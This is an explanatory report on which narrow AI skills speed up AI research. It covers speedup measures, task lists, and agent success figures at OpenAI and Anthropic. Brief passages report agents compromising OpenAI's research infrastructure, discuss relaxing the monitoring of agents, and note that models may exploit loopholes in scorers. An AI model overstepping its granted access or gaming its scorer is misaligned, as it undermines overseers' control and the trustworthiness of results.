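# Which Narrow Skills Speed Up AI Research Without General Intelligence

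## What it means to speed up AI research with narrow skills

AI research, which people in the industry usually call AI R&D (research and development), is the work of making AI systems better. It includes inventing new training methods, but also a great deal of engineering, experimentation, data collection and testing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 workshop, found that the leading companies already used their best models to help build better ones, and the practice has grown since. The models are much better at some of this work than at the rest. For instance, they write and repair code very well but are poor at deciding which question deserves a month of experiments. Well-informed people disagree about how much a company gains from this uneven help, and about whether the gain can become very large before any AI system can do everything a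 human researcher does.

### From an idea to a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers build it in two broad phases. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and picks up most of its general knowledge by doing so. Post-training then turns the network into a useful model. Reinforcement learning, a central method in this phase, has the model attempt problems repeatedly and strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training, although more computing power for pre-training still helps.

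Much of the research consists of changes to one of these phases. Suppose a researcher suspects that the pre-training data contains too many near-copies of the same web pages, and proposes removing them so that the model learns more per unit of computing power. Somebody then writes code to find the copies and fits it into the company's training software, which can take days. The team runs small experiments, training a few miniature models with the filter and a few without it. Analyzing the results takes judgment, because a small difference may be noise, the filter may have removed something valuable, or the code may have a bug. If the result holds up, the team repeats the test on larger models, since some changes that help small models don't help large ones. Many ideas are dropped before the last step, when someone decides whether to use the filter in the main training run, the very expensive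 one that produces the next frontier model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sometimes calls the ideas that survive "compute multipliers" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A filter that lets the company reach the same ability with half the computing power is a multiplier of two.

All of this requires both people (or AI systems doing their work) and computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers supply ideas and code, computing power runs the tests, and each limits how useful the other can be. Experiment compute is the computing power available for testing research ideas, as opposed to serving customers or running AI agents. Toner and colleagues distinguish research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, from research engineers,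 who write the code, fix the bugs and keep experiments from crashing. In practice the two jobs overlap, and other lists divide the work more finely, including one with six kinds of task. Research judgement, or research taste, is skill in choosing problems, experiments and ideas, and in deciding what the results mean.

### Agents and how to measure them

Most AI systems that do research work are agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. For example, an agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are convenient because anyone can repeat them, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that they may not reflect how far AI has automated research.

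One widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a large set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to the models. A ten-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. It does not mean that the model runs for ten hours or could take over somebody's ten-hour day. Doubling the horizon also does not mean doubling automation. METR (2026) points out that a better model may need half as many human interventions but fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more work.

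The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It is mainly useful for tracking how many points the best models gain each year and whether that rate is rising.

### Narrow skills, general intelligence and jaggedness

A narrow skill is the ability to do one class of research task well. A system with a narrow skill may also be able to do many other things. General intelligence is the ability to do the full range of human cognitive work, including work that is new to the system. This is a much higher standard than "general-purpose AI", the usual term for models that can attempt a wide variety of tasks but do some of them badly.

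A system with a jagged capability profile performs at or above expert level on some tasks and well below it on others, which places it between a single-skill system and a fully general one. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes generality as a floor from which spikes of ability rise. In this description, the height of the floor determines how close a system is to general intelligence, however tall the spikes are. The paper also proposes measuring the unevenness by subtracting the human average from the model's score on each task, then dividing by the human standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread).

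Morris and colleagues' worked example uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a hard mathematics contest, the model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average for human experts, or roughly in the top 3%. On a set of visual reasoning puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the average person, or around the bottom 16%. People's abilities are uneven too, but hardly anyone combines those two results. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, rose to 0.47 above average on the puzzles, so such a gap can close within one generation. Two benchmarks are very few for a profile, and they offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

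In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon measurements and added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. So these models have many skills that a research company would pay for but lack some that its staff use every week. This rules out general intelligence as defined above, but it doesn't show how much the missing skills affect the speed of research.

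### Four quantities that share the word "speedup"

Someone who says that AI makes research "ten times faster" could mean at least four things, and the numbers for each differ a lot. A hypothetical researcher helps distinguish them. She works fifty hours a week at an AI company and spends half that time coding.

**Task speedup** is how many times faster one kind of task gets done with AI than without it. If AI makes her coding ten times faster, 25 hours of it now take two and a half. This is the easiest of the four to test, but the result depends on what the AI is compared with. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either an older Claude model or a newer one, assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. That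 figure is relative to the older model, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI.

Estimates of the speedup also depend on which tasks are counted. METR (2026) separates the time saved on tasks people did before they had AI from the time saved on new tasks they choose now that they have it. People with a fast tool take on jobs they would never have done by hand. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, mentions colleagues who build an interactive diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. AI may save them an enormous amount of time on the diagram, but the diagram may barely help the research.

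**Researcher uplift** is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output, equivalent to speeding up all of their work by that factor. The hypothetical researcher still spends 25 hours a week reading, planning, meeting people and thinking about results. A week's work now takes her 27.5 hours instead of 50, so if she fills the free time with more of the same mix of work, her uplift is about 1.8. If AI also halved the 25 hours of other work, her uplift would be above three.

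To make large uplifts easier to picture, Cotra suggests imagining a researcher in a time warp who lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would be worth less, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain in a similar way, as if technical staff worked four hours in every hour. The amount of code produced is a poor measure of uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa's central estimate of the researcher uplift behind that increase, from coding agents alone, is about 2.5, and some of Kwa's colleagues think the evidence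 supports a lower figure.

**Research speedup** is the factor by which AI raises the rate of research results when computing power is held fixed. The hypothetical researcher and her colleagues now have 1.8 times as many ideas ready to test, but the same computing cluster. They can drop weaker ideas, design tests that need less computing power, and catch bugs before starting an overnight run, but some good ideas still have to wait for computing time. Suppose useful results arrive 1.4 times as fast as before.

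**Pace of capability progress** is how fast new models improve on a fixed scale of ability such as the ECI, whatever the cause. At the invented company, half of each year's improvement used to come from better methods and half from larger training runs. The methods now improve 1.4 times as fast, but the training runs grow at the same rate as before, so tenfold faster coding makes the models improve only about 1.2 times as fast. Different assumptions would give a different figure, and the case leaves out any help that AI gives outside coding. But the gain shrinks at each step because the result also depends on something that has not sped up, and that is true at real companies as well.

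The claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress is far stronger than the claim that it has doubled coding speed, because it implies a much larger uplift to researchers. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra reasons that if AI caused the doubling, methods must be improving two to three times as fast, which would require a researcher uplift of four to nine times. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, Cotra guesses that the present uplift is around ten times.

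The pace of progress can also change for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through intermediate steps before answering. Humans could have invented these models without help from AI. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to growth in experiment compute. Conversely, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

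### The two theses

One view is that a few strong skills are enough to speed up AI research greatly. Much research time goes into engineering, so a system that excels at engineering speeds up the slowest part of the work. Morris and colleagues add that a system very good at scheduling experiments and optimising low-level code might let the same hardware run more tests. Faster research then brings the next model sooner, and that model takes over more of the tasks. Toner and colleagues describe a version in which the speedup starts at perhaps 20% and compounds to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, as AI overcomes the remaining obstacles. On this view, the process may eventually produce general intelligence but doesn't need it to start. Full automation, in which AI does every task of AI research without human work, would also come late in the process and isn't needed to start it. *The Economics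 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists, among other evidence for acceleration, OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding assistance grew a hundredfold in six months.

The opposing thesis is that the weakest necessary skill, or computing power, sets the pace. Its proponents usually cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process brings diminishing returns because the other parts become the limit. If AI writes all the code but cannot tell a promising research programme from a dull one, progress still depends on people who can. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation uncovers new kinds of work that only humans can do. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives reasons why the gaps in AI's abilities may last. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of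 success, which many tasks do not provide, and much of what an experienced person knows about a workplace is hard to put into a form that a model can read. Even a system with no gaps would have to wait for its experiments to finish.

Much of this dispute depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which economists use to measure how easily one input replaces another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, and when it is above 1, more of the other input can make up for the shortage. Kwa uses left and right shoes as an example of poor substitutes, and butter and margarine as an example of good ones. The first thesis requires fast code to make up for at least some of the missing judgement and machines, or AI to supply those too before they limit progress. The second requires research inputs to be harder to substitute, more like left and right shoes.

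Toner and colleagues doubt that early evidence will settle whether progress will be fast or slow, because each side can explain results that seem to count against its view. If AI fails at a task, people who expect fast progress can blame clumsy software tools that someone will soon fix. If the list of automated tasks grows, people who expect slow progress can say that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

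## The tasks of AI research and how well AI does each

How much a few strong skills can speed up AI research depends on what other tasks the research involves. Until recently, forecasters had little direct evidence about this and relied on substitutes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes two of them. The essay series *Situational Awareness* extrapolated the growth of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) to a level where an automated researcher seemed plausible. The scenario *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would become a superhuman coder.

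Both methods extrapolate something easy to measure. But an agent that can fine-tune a small, old model may still be very bad at coordinating five projects across a million lines of code when nobody has defined success. Epoch AI wanted a list of all the tasks in AI research, to show which of them a rising benchmark score covers.

### A list of more than sixty tasks

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. For the US economy they use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has fifteen tasks. The first is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That covers almost everything such a researcher does, from restarting a crashed training run to inventing a new training method. With tasks defined this broadly,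 the database cannot show AI taking over one part of the job years before another.

Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list from earlier literature and brainstorming. It has six phases, which divide into subcategories and then into more than sixty tasks. The "Run" phase, for example, covers monitoring runs, operating hardware, and maintaining stable systems for serving finished models. Monitoring runs includes tasks such as catching problems as they emerge and restoring the run. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, highlights three of the listed choices in the "Decide" phase: which experiment to run next, whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, and what to put into the main model. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a filter for near-copies of web pages.

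| Phase | Typical work | In the filter project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing the next experiment; committing computing power to a project; choosing what goes into the main model | Giving the filter a month of someone's time |
| Design | Developing research ideas; writing engineering specifications | Planning a fair comparison of filtered and unfiltered data |
| Build | Writing research code; assembling datasets | Writing the filter and producing the cleaned data |
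| Run | Monitoring training runs; keeping clusters healthy; serving finished models | Training the small test models and restarting any that crash |
| Analyze | Interpreting experiments; studying models; following outside work | Judging whether the improvement is real |
| Communicate | Reporting findings; giving feedback; passing on decisions | Writing the memo that recommends the filter |

Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate the two parts at very different times. It gave the most detail on tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. It also considered sorting the work by pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model), but then "writing code for experiments" would have appeared under several headings.

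Each task also gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. In the examples on the right, an engineer has to watch a training run overnight.

| Level | What AI does | Watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | The engineer watches the charts alone |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The engineer asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar error |
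| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; the person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the charts |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls | An agent investigates a fault the engineer has spotted |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises and approves | An agent watches all night, finds the fault and proposes a repair |
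| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The agent repairs the run and the engineer sleeps |

An automation level describes who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. AI that only assists with a piece of code (level 2) might let a programmer finish it five times sooner, while an agent that leads a task (level 4) might take all night and then need a morning of corrections from its supervisor. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings in its own list are subjective, and it asked researchers at AI companies to correct them. By September, OpenAI had sorted its researchers' use of agents by the scheme's six phases, and Anthropic had applied the six levels to its own work.

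### What OpenAI's researchers give to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at API prices, the rates that outside customers pay. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

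A second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher's coding-agent use reached $2,400 a day in October. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000, up from about $7,000 in August. Emberson's Epoch AI analysis, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fits a trend to this spending that matches the rise from August to October. The amount of work done may have grown much more slowly, since OpenAI says part of the increase can come from a switch to more expensive models, or from changes in how the models behave and in the software around them.

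The other widely quoted measure is running time. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure reached 5.7 by November. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day and warns against reading it as three days of research. Many agents run side by side, and some work for other agents. The total also counts six hours spent on a dead end the same as six hours spent fixing a serious bug.

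OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by Epoch AI's task list. In January, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share. By August, every kind of work had grown, with notable rises in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

That last finding fits OpenAI's description, in which people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. But a token count is a poor measure of planning. Choosing between two projects may take a paragraph, while the code for either one takes thousands of lines, so agents could influence many choices even if planning accounts for a small share of tokens.

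Scientists elsewhere do ask AI for this kind of advice. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring new directions often asked it what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for criticism or refinement. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, which is very different from the mix at OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect because academics using a chatbot do different work from company engineers with a cluster, and this study counted messages rather than tokens. A usage profile reflects people's jobs and tools as well as what AI is good at.

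### How often the agents succeed

To measure success, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The September analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks.

Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate a lot. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and that 30 of those succeeded. The published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on the other 40. The uncertain tasks probably also differ from the rest, because a test suite passes or fails, while a long exchange about a puzzling result may leave nobody sure whether it helped. So the rates are likely to be most reliable for engineering and least reliable for analysis and design.

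The November figures, reported by EconoTimes, count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. In October, agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They finished 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the numbers don't continue the September series.

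The figures suggest that agents finish half of these requests alone when the tasks are around two or three hours long. That isn't a time horizon in METR's sense, because OpenAI's researchers asked for whatever they needed that day, and any help disqualified a task.

The researchers also chose what to ask for, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed between March and October. Such a change could in principle account for the whole improvement. If agents finish 46% of routine requests and no awkward ones, a researcher who makes equal numbers of both sees a success rate of 23%. If she stops making the awkward requests because they keep failing, her rate doubles to 46% even though the agents haven't changed.

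This probably isn't the main explanation. OpenAI's internal data suggest that researchers have been giving agents longer, higher-level tasks over time, which should lower the success rate. If so, the agents improved by more than the figures show. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the data leave out the awkward jobs that researchers keep for themselves.

#### Monitoring and serving code

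Success rates differ more between types of task than they have changed over time. From August 1 to October 18, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code. Inference and serving code runs a finished model, and it has to answer many requests at once, quickly and reliably, on expensive hardware.

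The second figure is a rate of unassisted success, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, took it to mean that agents fail at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. In a made-up example, an agent gets 100 such tasks, finishes 25 alone, finishes 45 after a person steps in, and never finishes the other 30. Its unassisted success rate is 25%, but it fails at 30% of the tasks, and its work on the 45 assisted ones may still have saved somebody a lot of time. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one intervention.

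The gap between 79% and 25% also reflects both the AI's skill and the difficulty of the tasks. Checking a run's charts for trouble may be quick, while writing new serving code can take days, so a fairer comparison would match the tasks by length. Even so, a company can hand over most of its run monitoring to AI and expect only occasional interruptions. It still needs engineers who know the serving code well, because they will have to step in most of the time.

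#### The cost of stepping in

Interventions range from a one-line correction to an afternoon of work. The academic scientists in the study by Liao and colleagues followed up after about a third of their requests to have the AI's output clarified, checked or revised. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This makes it harder to save experts' time, because the requests that need the most follow-up also need the scarcest experts.

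Agents also often wait for those people. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that its Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. This suggests that human attention is often scarcer than the agents' working time, although idle agents cost a company much less than idle staff, and the figure may well include sessions that people leave open over lunch.

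In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. OpenAI used the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% unassisted success rate on tasks of less than a day is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction, but it means the system still takes up a good deal of its supervisors' time.

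#### What the researchers think

OpenAI's staff praise agents most for fixing problems with the company's internal research infrastructure, and the staff's behavior supports this. Several teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on improving its systems. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they have not moved to another channel staffed by people. Each question an agent answers also saves time for the colleague who would otherwise have answered it.

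OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. According to EconoTimes, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Taken literally, the second answer means that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so each of the six does the work of about 1.7. The implied researcher uplift would be somewhat lower, because a team's output doesn't shrink in proportion to its size. The answers are also guesses about a hypothetical trade.

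The largest absolute increase in researchers' own time was in safety and alignment, where contributions, counted in workweeks, rose 77% from January through September. OpenAI calls the count a proxy for where people directed their effort. It links the increase to new hires, transfers, and the aftermath of a July hacking incident that involved its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These causes have little to do with how good the agents are at research, but they could change the mix of tasks that agents receive, and therefore the overall success rate.

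### How much of the work AI leads at Anthropic

Anthropic tried to rate all of its research and engineering, including work that nobody had given to an agent, whereas OpenAI had counted how often agents succeed at the tasks people give them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, proposes this rating as one of three things for the public to track. The other two are how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power.

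IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built its index. The company collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of which are categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI do each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level from 0 to 5.

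The result made headlines such as Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. By August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it (level 3 or higher), though none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at exactly level 3, where agents do large chunks but a person directs them closely and makes the decisions.

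Some of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. If many tasks were already near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement in the models would have moved many of them past level 3 at about the same time. The share could also stall for months while the models continue to improve, if the remaining tasks are mostly near the bottom of level 3.

The method has two weaknesses that would tend to make AI's part look larger than it is. Claude did both the investigating and the grading, and two copies of a model can easily make the same mistake about how much people contribute. Written records are also incomplete. If two senior researchers decide a project's future in conversation, the sampled logs and Slack messages may contain only the list of tasks that followed. In addition, the tasks date from July, when the staff had already reorganized their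 work around agents, so some may be tasks that nobody would have attempted by hand.

#### Two readings of the same share

AI now appears to take part in nearly all execution work, meaning everything apart from reviewing and deciding, and to finish a growing minority of it alone. Pistillo and colleagues read these numbers as a sign that companies are close to handing over all of this work. That is hard to accept, because agents at OpenAI needed help with most tasks of four to eight hours and with about three quarters of the serving code. Level 3 is also, by definition, work in which people remain closely involved.

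Their executive summary takes the 26% to mean that companies increasingly hand over high-level decisions, including those about safety and deployment. The figure can't support that conclusion, because an agent can lead the cleaning of a dataset without deciding anything important. Later in the report, they more cautiously call decision-making the least advanced part of the process and say that people still set the broad direction and make the major go/no-go decisions.

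Their stronger argument is that a company-wide share of AI-led tasks can hide closed loops, which are lines of research in which AI leads every task. In a company with 20 lines of research and ten tasks in each, AI might lead 52 of the 200 tasks, or 26%. If those 52 are spread evenly, every line has two or three AI-led tasks and has to wait for people on the rest. But the same 52 could make up five complete lines plus two tasks elsewhere. Those five lines would then need people only to supervise and approve, while most of the company worked much as before. Progress in those five lines might be very fast, but the company-wide share would still be 26%.

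Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction. They recommend that companies publish the level of automation for each category of task and flag every line of research that AI leads from start to finish. OpenAI already publishes success rates for individual categories, but not automation levels, so nobody can yet compare the two companies' profiles.

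### A profile from a small open project

Another set of ratings comes from outside the American companies. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model of about seven billion parameters that a team at two Chinese institutes, Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, trained from scratch. Each researcher directed a group of agents that processed data, operated the cluster and ran quick diagnostic tests. Afterwards, nine core contributors rated how autonomously the agents had worked. They gave higher ratings to experimentation, monitoring and deployment than to architecture and the design of learning algorithms, because the latter depended more on human judgment and direction.

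These ratings are weak evidence because they come from nine people who helped to build the workflow, and a high rating for autonomy doesn't prove that the work was good. They are still useful because they show a similar profile to OpenAI's figures, even though the project was much smaller and trained a much smaller model. Monitoring is near the top in both. The low rating for architecture adds information that OpenAI's figures hardly cover, since OpenAI's researchers give agents so little high-level planning.

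One of the team's experiments helps explain the low rating. Language models use attention to relate each token to earlier ones. Attention over the entire text is slow when the text is long, so the team tried mixing full-attention layers with "sliding-window" layers, which cover only a short stretch of preceding text. With five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer, the test model matched the error of full attention (a loss of 1.93) and processed the most text per second. With three for each full-attention layer, the loss was slightly better, at 1.92, but the model ran a little slower.

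The team chose five to one. An agent could run all of these tests overnight, and the code is not especially hard. The choice is harder because someone must decide how much speed a hundredth of a point of loss is worth. The quality tests also used only 10 billion tokens of training data and passages of about 4,000 tokens, while the real model would train on more than four trillion tokens and handle passages of 256,000. The tests cannot show whether such a small difference would persist at that scale.

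On Epoch AI's list, this small project includes "Build", "Run" and "Analyze" work that agents do fairly well. The "Decide" task that follows takes a few minutes and affects everything afterwards, but a count of tasks or hours would give it almost no weight.

### Work that the list leaves out

Any list of research tasks reflects how people did research when the list was written. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Epoch AI's list covers research decisions but not safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. That decision hardly existed a few years ago, but it now directly affects research speed, because tighter monitoring and stricter permissions can slow or stop the agents. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its teams then had to rearrange their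 work to fit a more restricted environment. Even excellent scores on every listed task would not have predicted this delay.

Agents also create more ordinary work, as the "expanding pie" argument predicts. The ZGCM-1 team kept a shared collection of background documents, tested scripts and debugging experience for its agents to use. Someone has to decide what belongs in it and remove advice that no longer applies. This work doesn't fit very well under either "Build" or "Communicate", and there may be more of it as the number of agents grows.

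Some tasks that AI does badly today may also become unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo that summarizes the main lessons of a project. People need such memos because they can't read everything their colleagues have done. Agents may have other ways to share what they know, in which case writing poor memos wouldn't slow them down.

Epoch AI also raises the larger possibility that AI makes progress by routes that don't resemble human research. There is already an example in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by running around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person thousands of years to read. No mathematics department works like that, and a list of what mathematicians do would have been a poor guide to whether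 the approach would succeed. AI research may be harder to advance this way, because a computer can check a proof at once, but many ideas about training each need their own training run to test.

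## Engineering skills and work whose results can be checked

Easy checking also helps explain which research tasks AI learned first. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a published account of the model's abilities and risks) includes results from tests METR ran before the model's release. METR found the model especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of objective feedback. The model was impressive at making a small language model train faster, but was below expert level at open-ended research and at reasoning about conceptual arguments.

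Four conditions account for much of this difference: a reliable score that is easy to obtain, fast feedback, tolerance for failed attempts, and plenty of practice in training.

### The four conditions

A score shows whether an attempt worked without a person having to review it, but it's hard to find one that is both fast and reliable. A test suite runs quickly but misses any problem its author didn't think of. A panel of senior researchers might judge a research plan well, but would need an afternoon for each one. Continuous scores also help because they measure partial progress. If a change makes a program 2% faster, the agent has a reason to continue in that direction, whereas a failed pass/fail test often doesn't show how close the attempt came.

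The speed of feedback determines how many ideas an agent can try. In a day, an agent can run 288 five-minute tests but only two twelve-hour training runs. More agents help only if there are machines to run their tests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this need for computing time in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. Each check has a fixed time budget, so the computing time for checks grows in proportion to the number of calls to the language model.

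A weak skill can be useful when failure is tolerable. An agent that solves a problem on only 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a reliable score can identify the success. But this works only if the failed attempts do no harm. Researchers can discard a slow program, but a bad change to a frontier training run can waste days of the whole cluster's time. Attempts are also rarely independent, because a model may misunderstand a problem in the same way each time.

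The last condition is practice. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and developers can produce coding tasks in bulk. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5.1 specifically on tasks like the small-model one. If so, the result still shows a real skill, but it's weaker evidence that the model can do related tasks. Companies have more control over practice than over the other conditions because they can build training environments (tasks with a workspace and a scorer) wherever they want a model to improve. However, they can't give a model a thousand frontier training runs to practice on.

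### Which research work meets them

Engineering work meets the conditions to different degrees.

| Work | Score | Wait for feedback | Cost of a failed attempt | Practice material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing research code | Tests catch crashes and wrong outputs, but not badly designed experiments | Seconds to minutes | Low | Huge amounts of public code |
| Debugging infrastructure | The job runs again, though some faults only distort results | Minutes to hours | Low on a copy, high on a live cluster | Past faults with known causes |
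| Watching training runs | Crashes are obvious, odd curves are ambiguous | Minutes to days | Low for a false alarm, high for a wrong repair | Many small runs, few large ones |
| Optimizing kernels | Correct output and running time | Seconds to minutes | Very low | Any number of operations and chips |
| Generating data and environments | Often easy for one item, hard for a whole collection | Seconds for an item, days for a collection | Low if a filter catches bad items | Existing datasets and tasks |

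Kernels are small programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two large matrices, on an AI chip. They fit the conditions almost perfectly because comparing a kernel's output with a reference program's shows whether it is correct, timing it gives a score, and a failed attempt uses only a little chip time.

Research code is almost as easy to check, but its mistakes can go unnoticed. If a filter meant to remove near-duplicate web pages deletes the wrong ones, the program may still run without errors and produce a believable comparison. Similarly, when a job runs again after debugging, the crash is fixed but the results may still be wrong.

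Watching a training run involves spotting trouble and deciding what to do about it. Mistakes in spotting trouble are fairly minor, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an engineer's time. Mistakes in deciding how to respond are much more serious, because a sudden rise in the model's error may disappear by itself or ruin the run, and waiting to find out is expensive. Chan and colleagues describe this work as relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, with little data on how well AI does it. OpenAI's later figure of 79% unassisted success is encouraging, but it covers monitoring in general rather than the hardest interventions.

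A program can check only part of what makes generated data useful. It can check a million mathematics problems and discard the ones with wrong answers, so even a mediocre generator is useful. But the remaining problems may still be too easy or too repetitive to teach a model anything, and finding that out takes a training run. Mistakes in environments are worse, because a model may learn to exploit a loophole in the scorer. Still, AI that builds good environments lets models practice other skills, so progress here could improve a wider range of skills than progress on kernels.

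### AlphaEvolve and its loop

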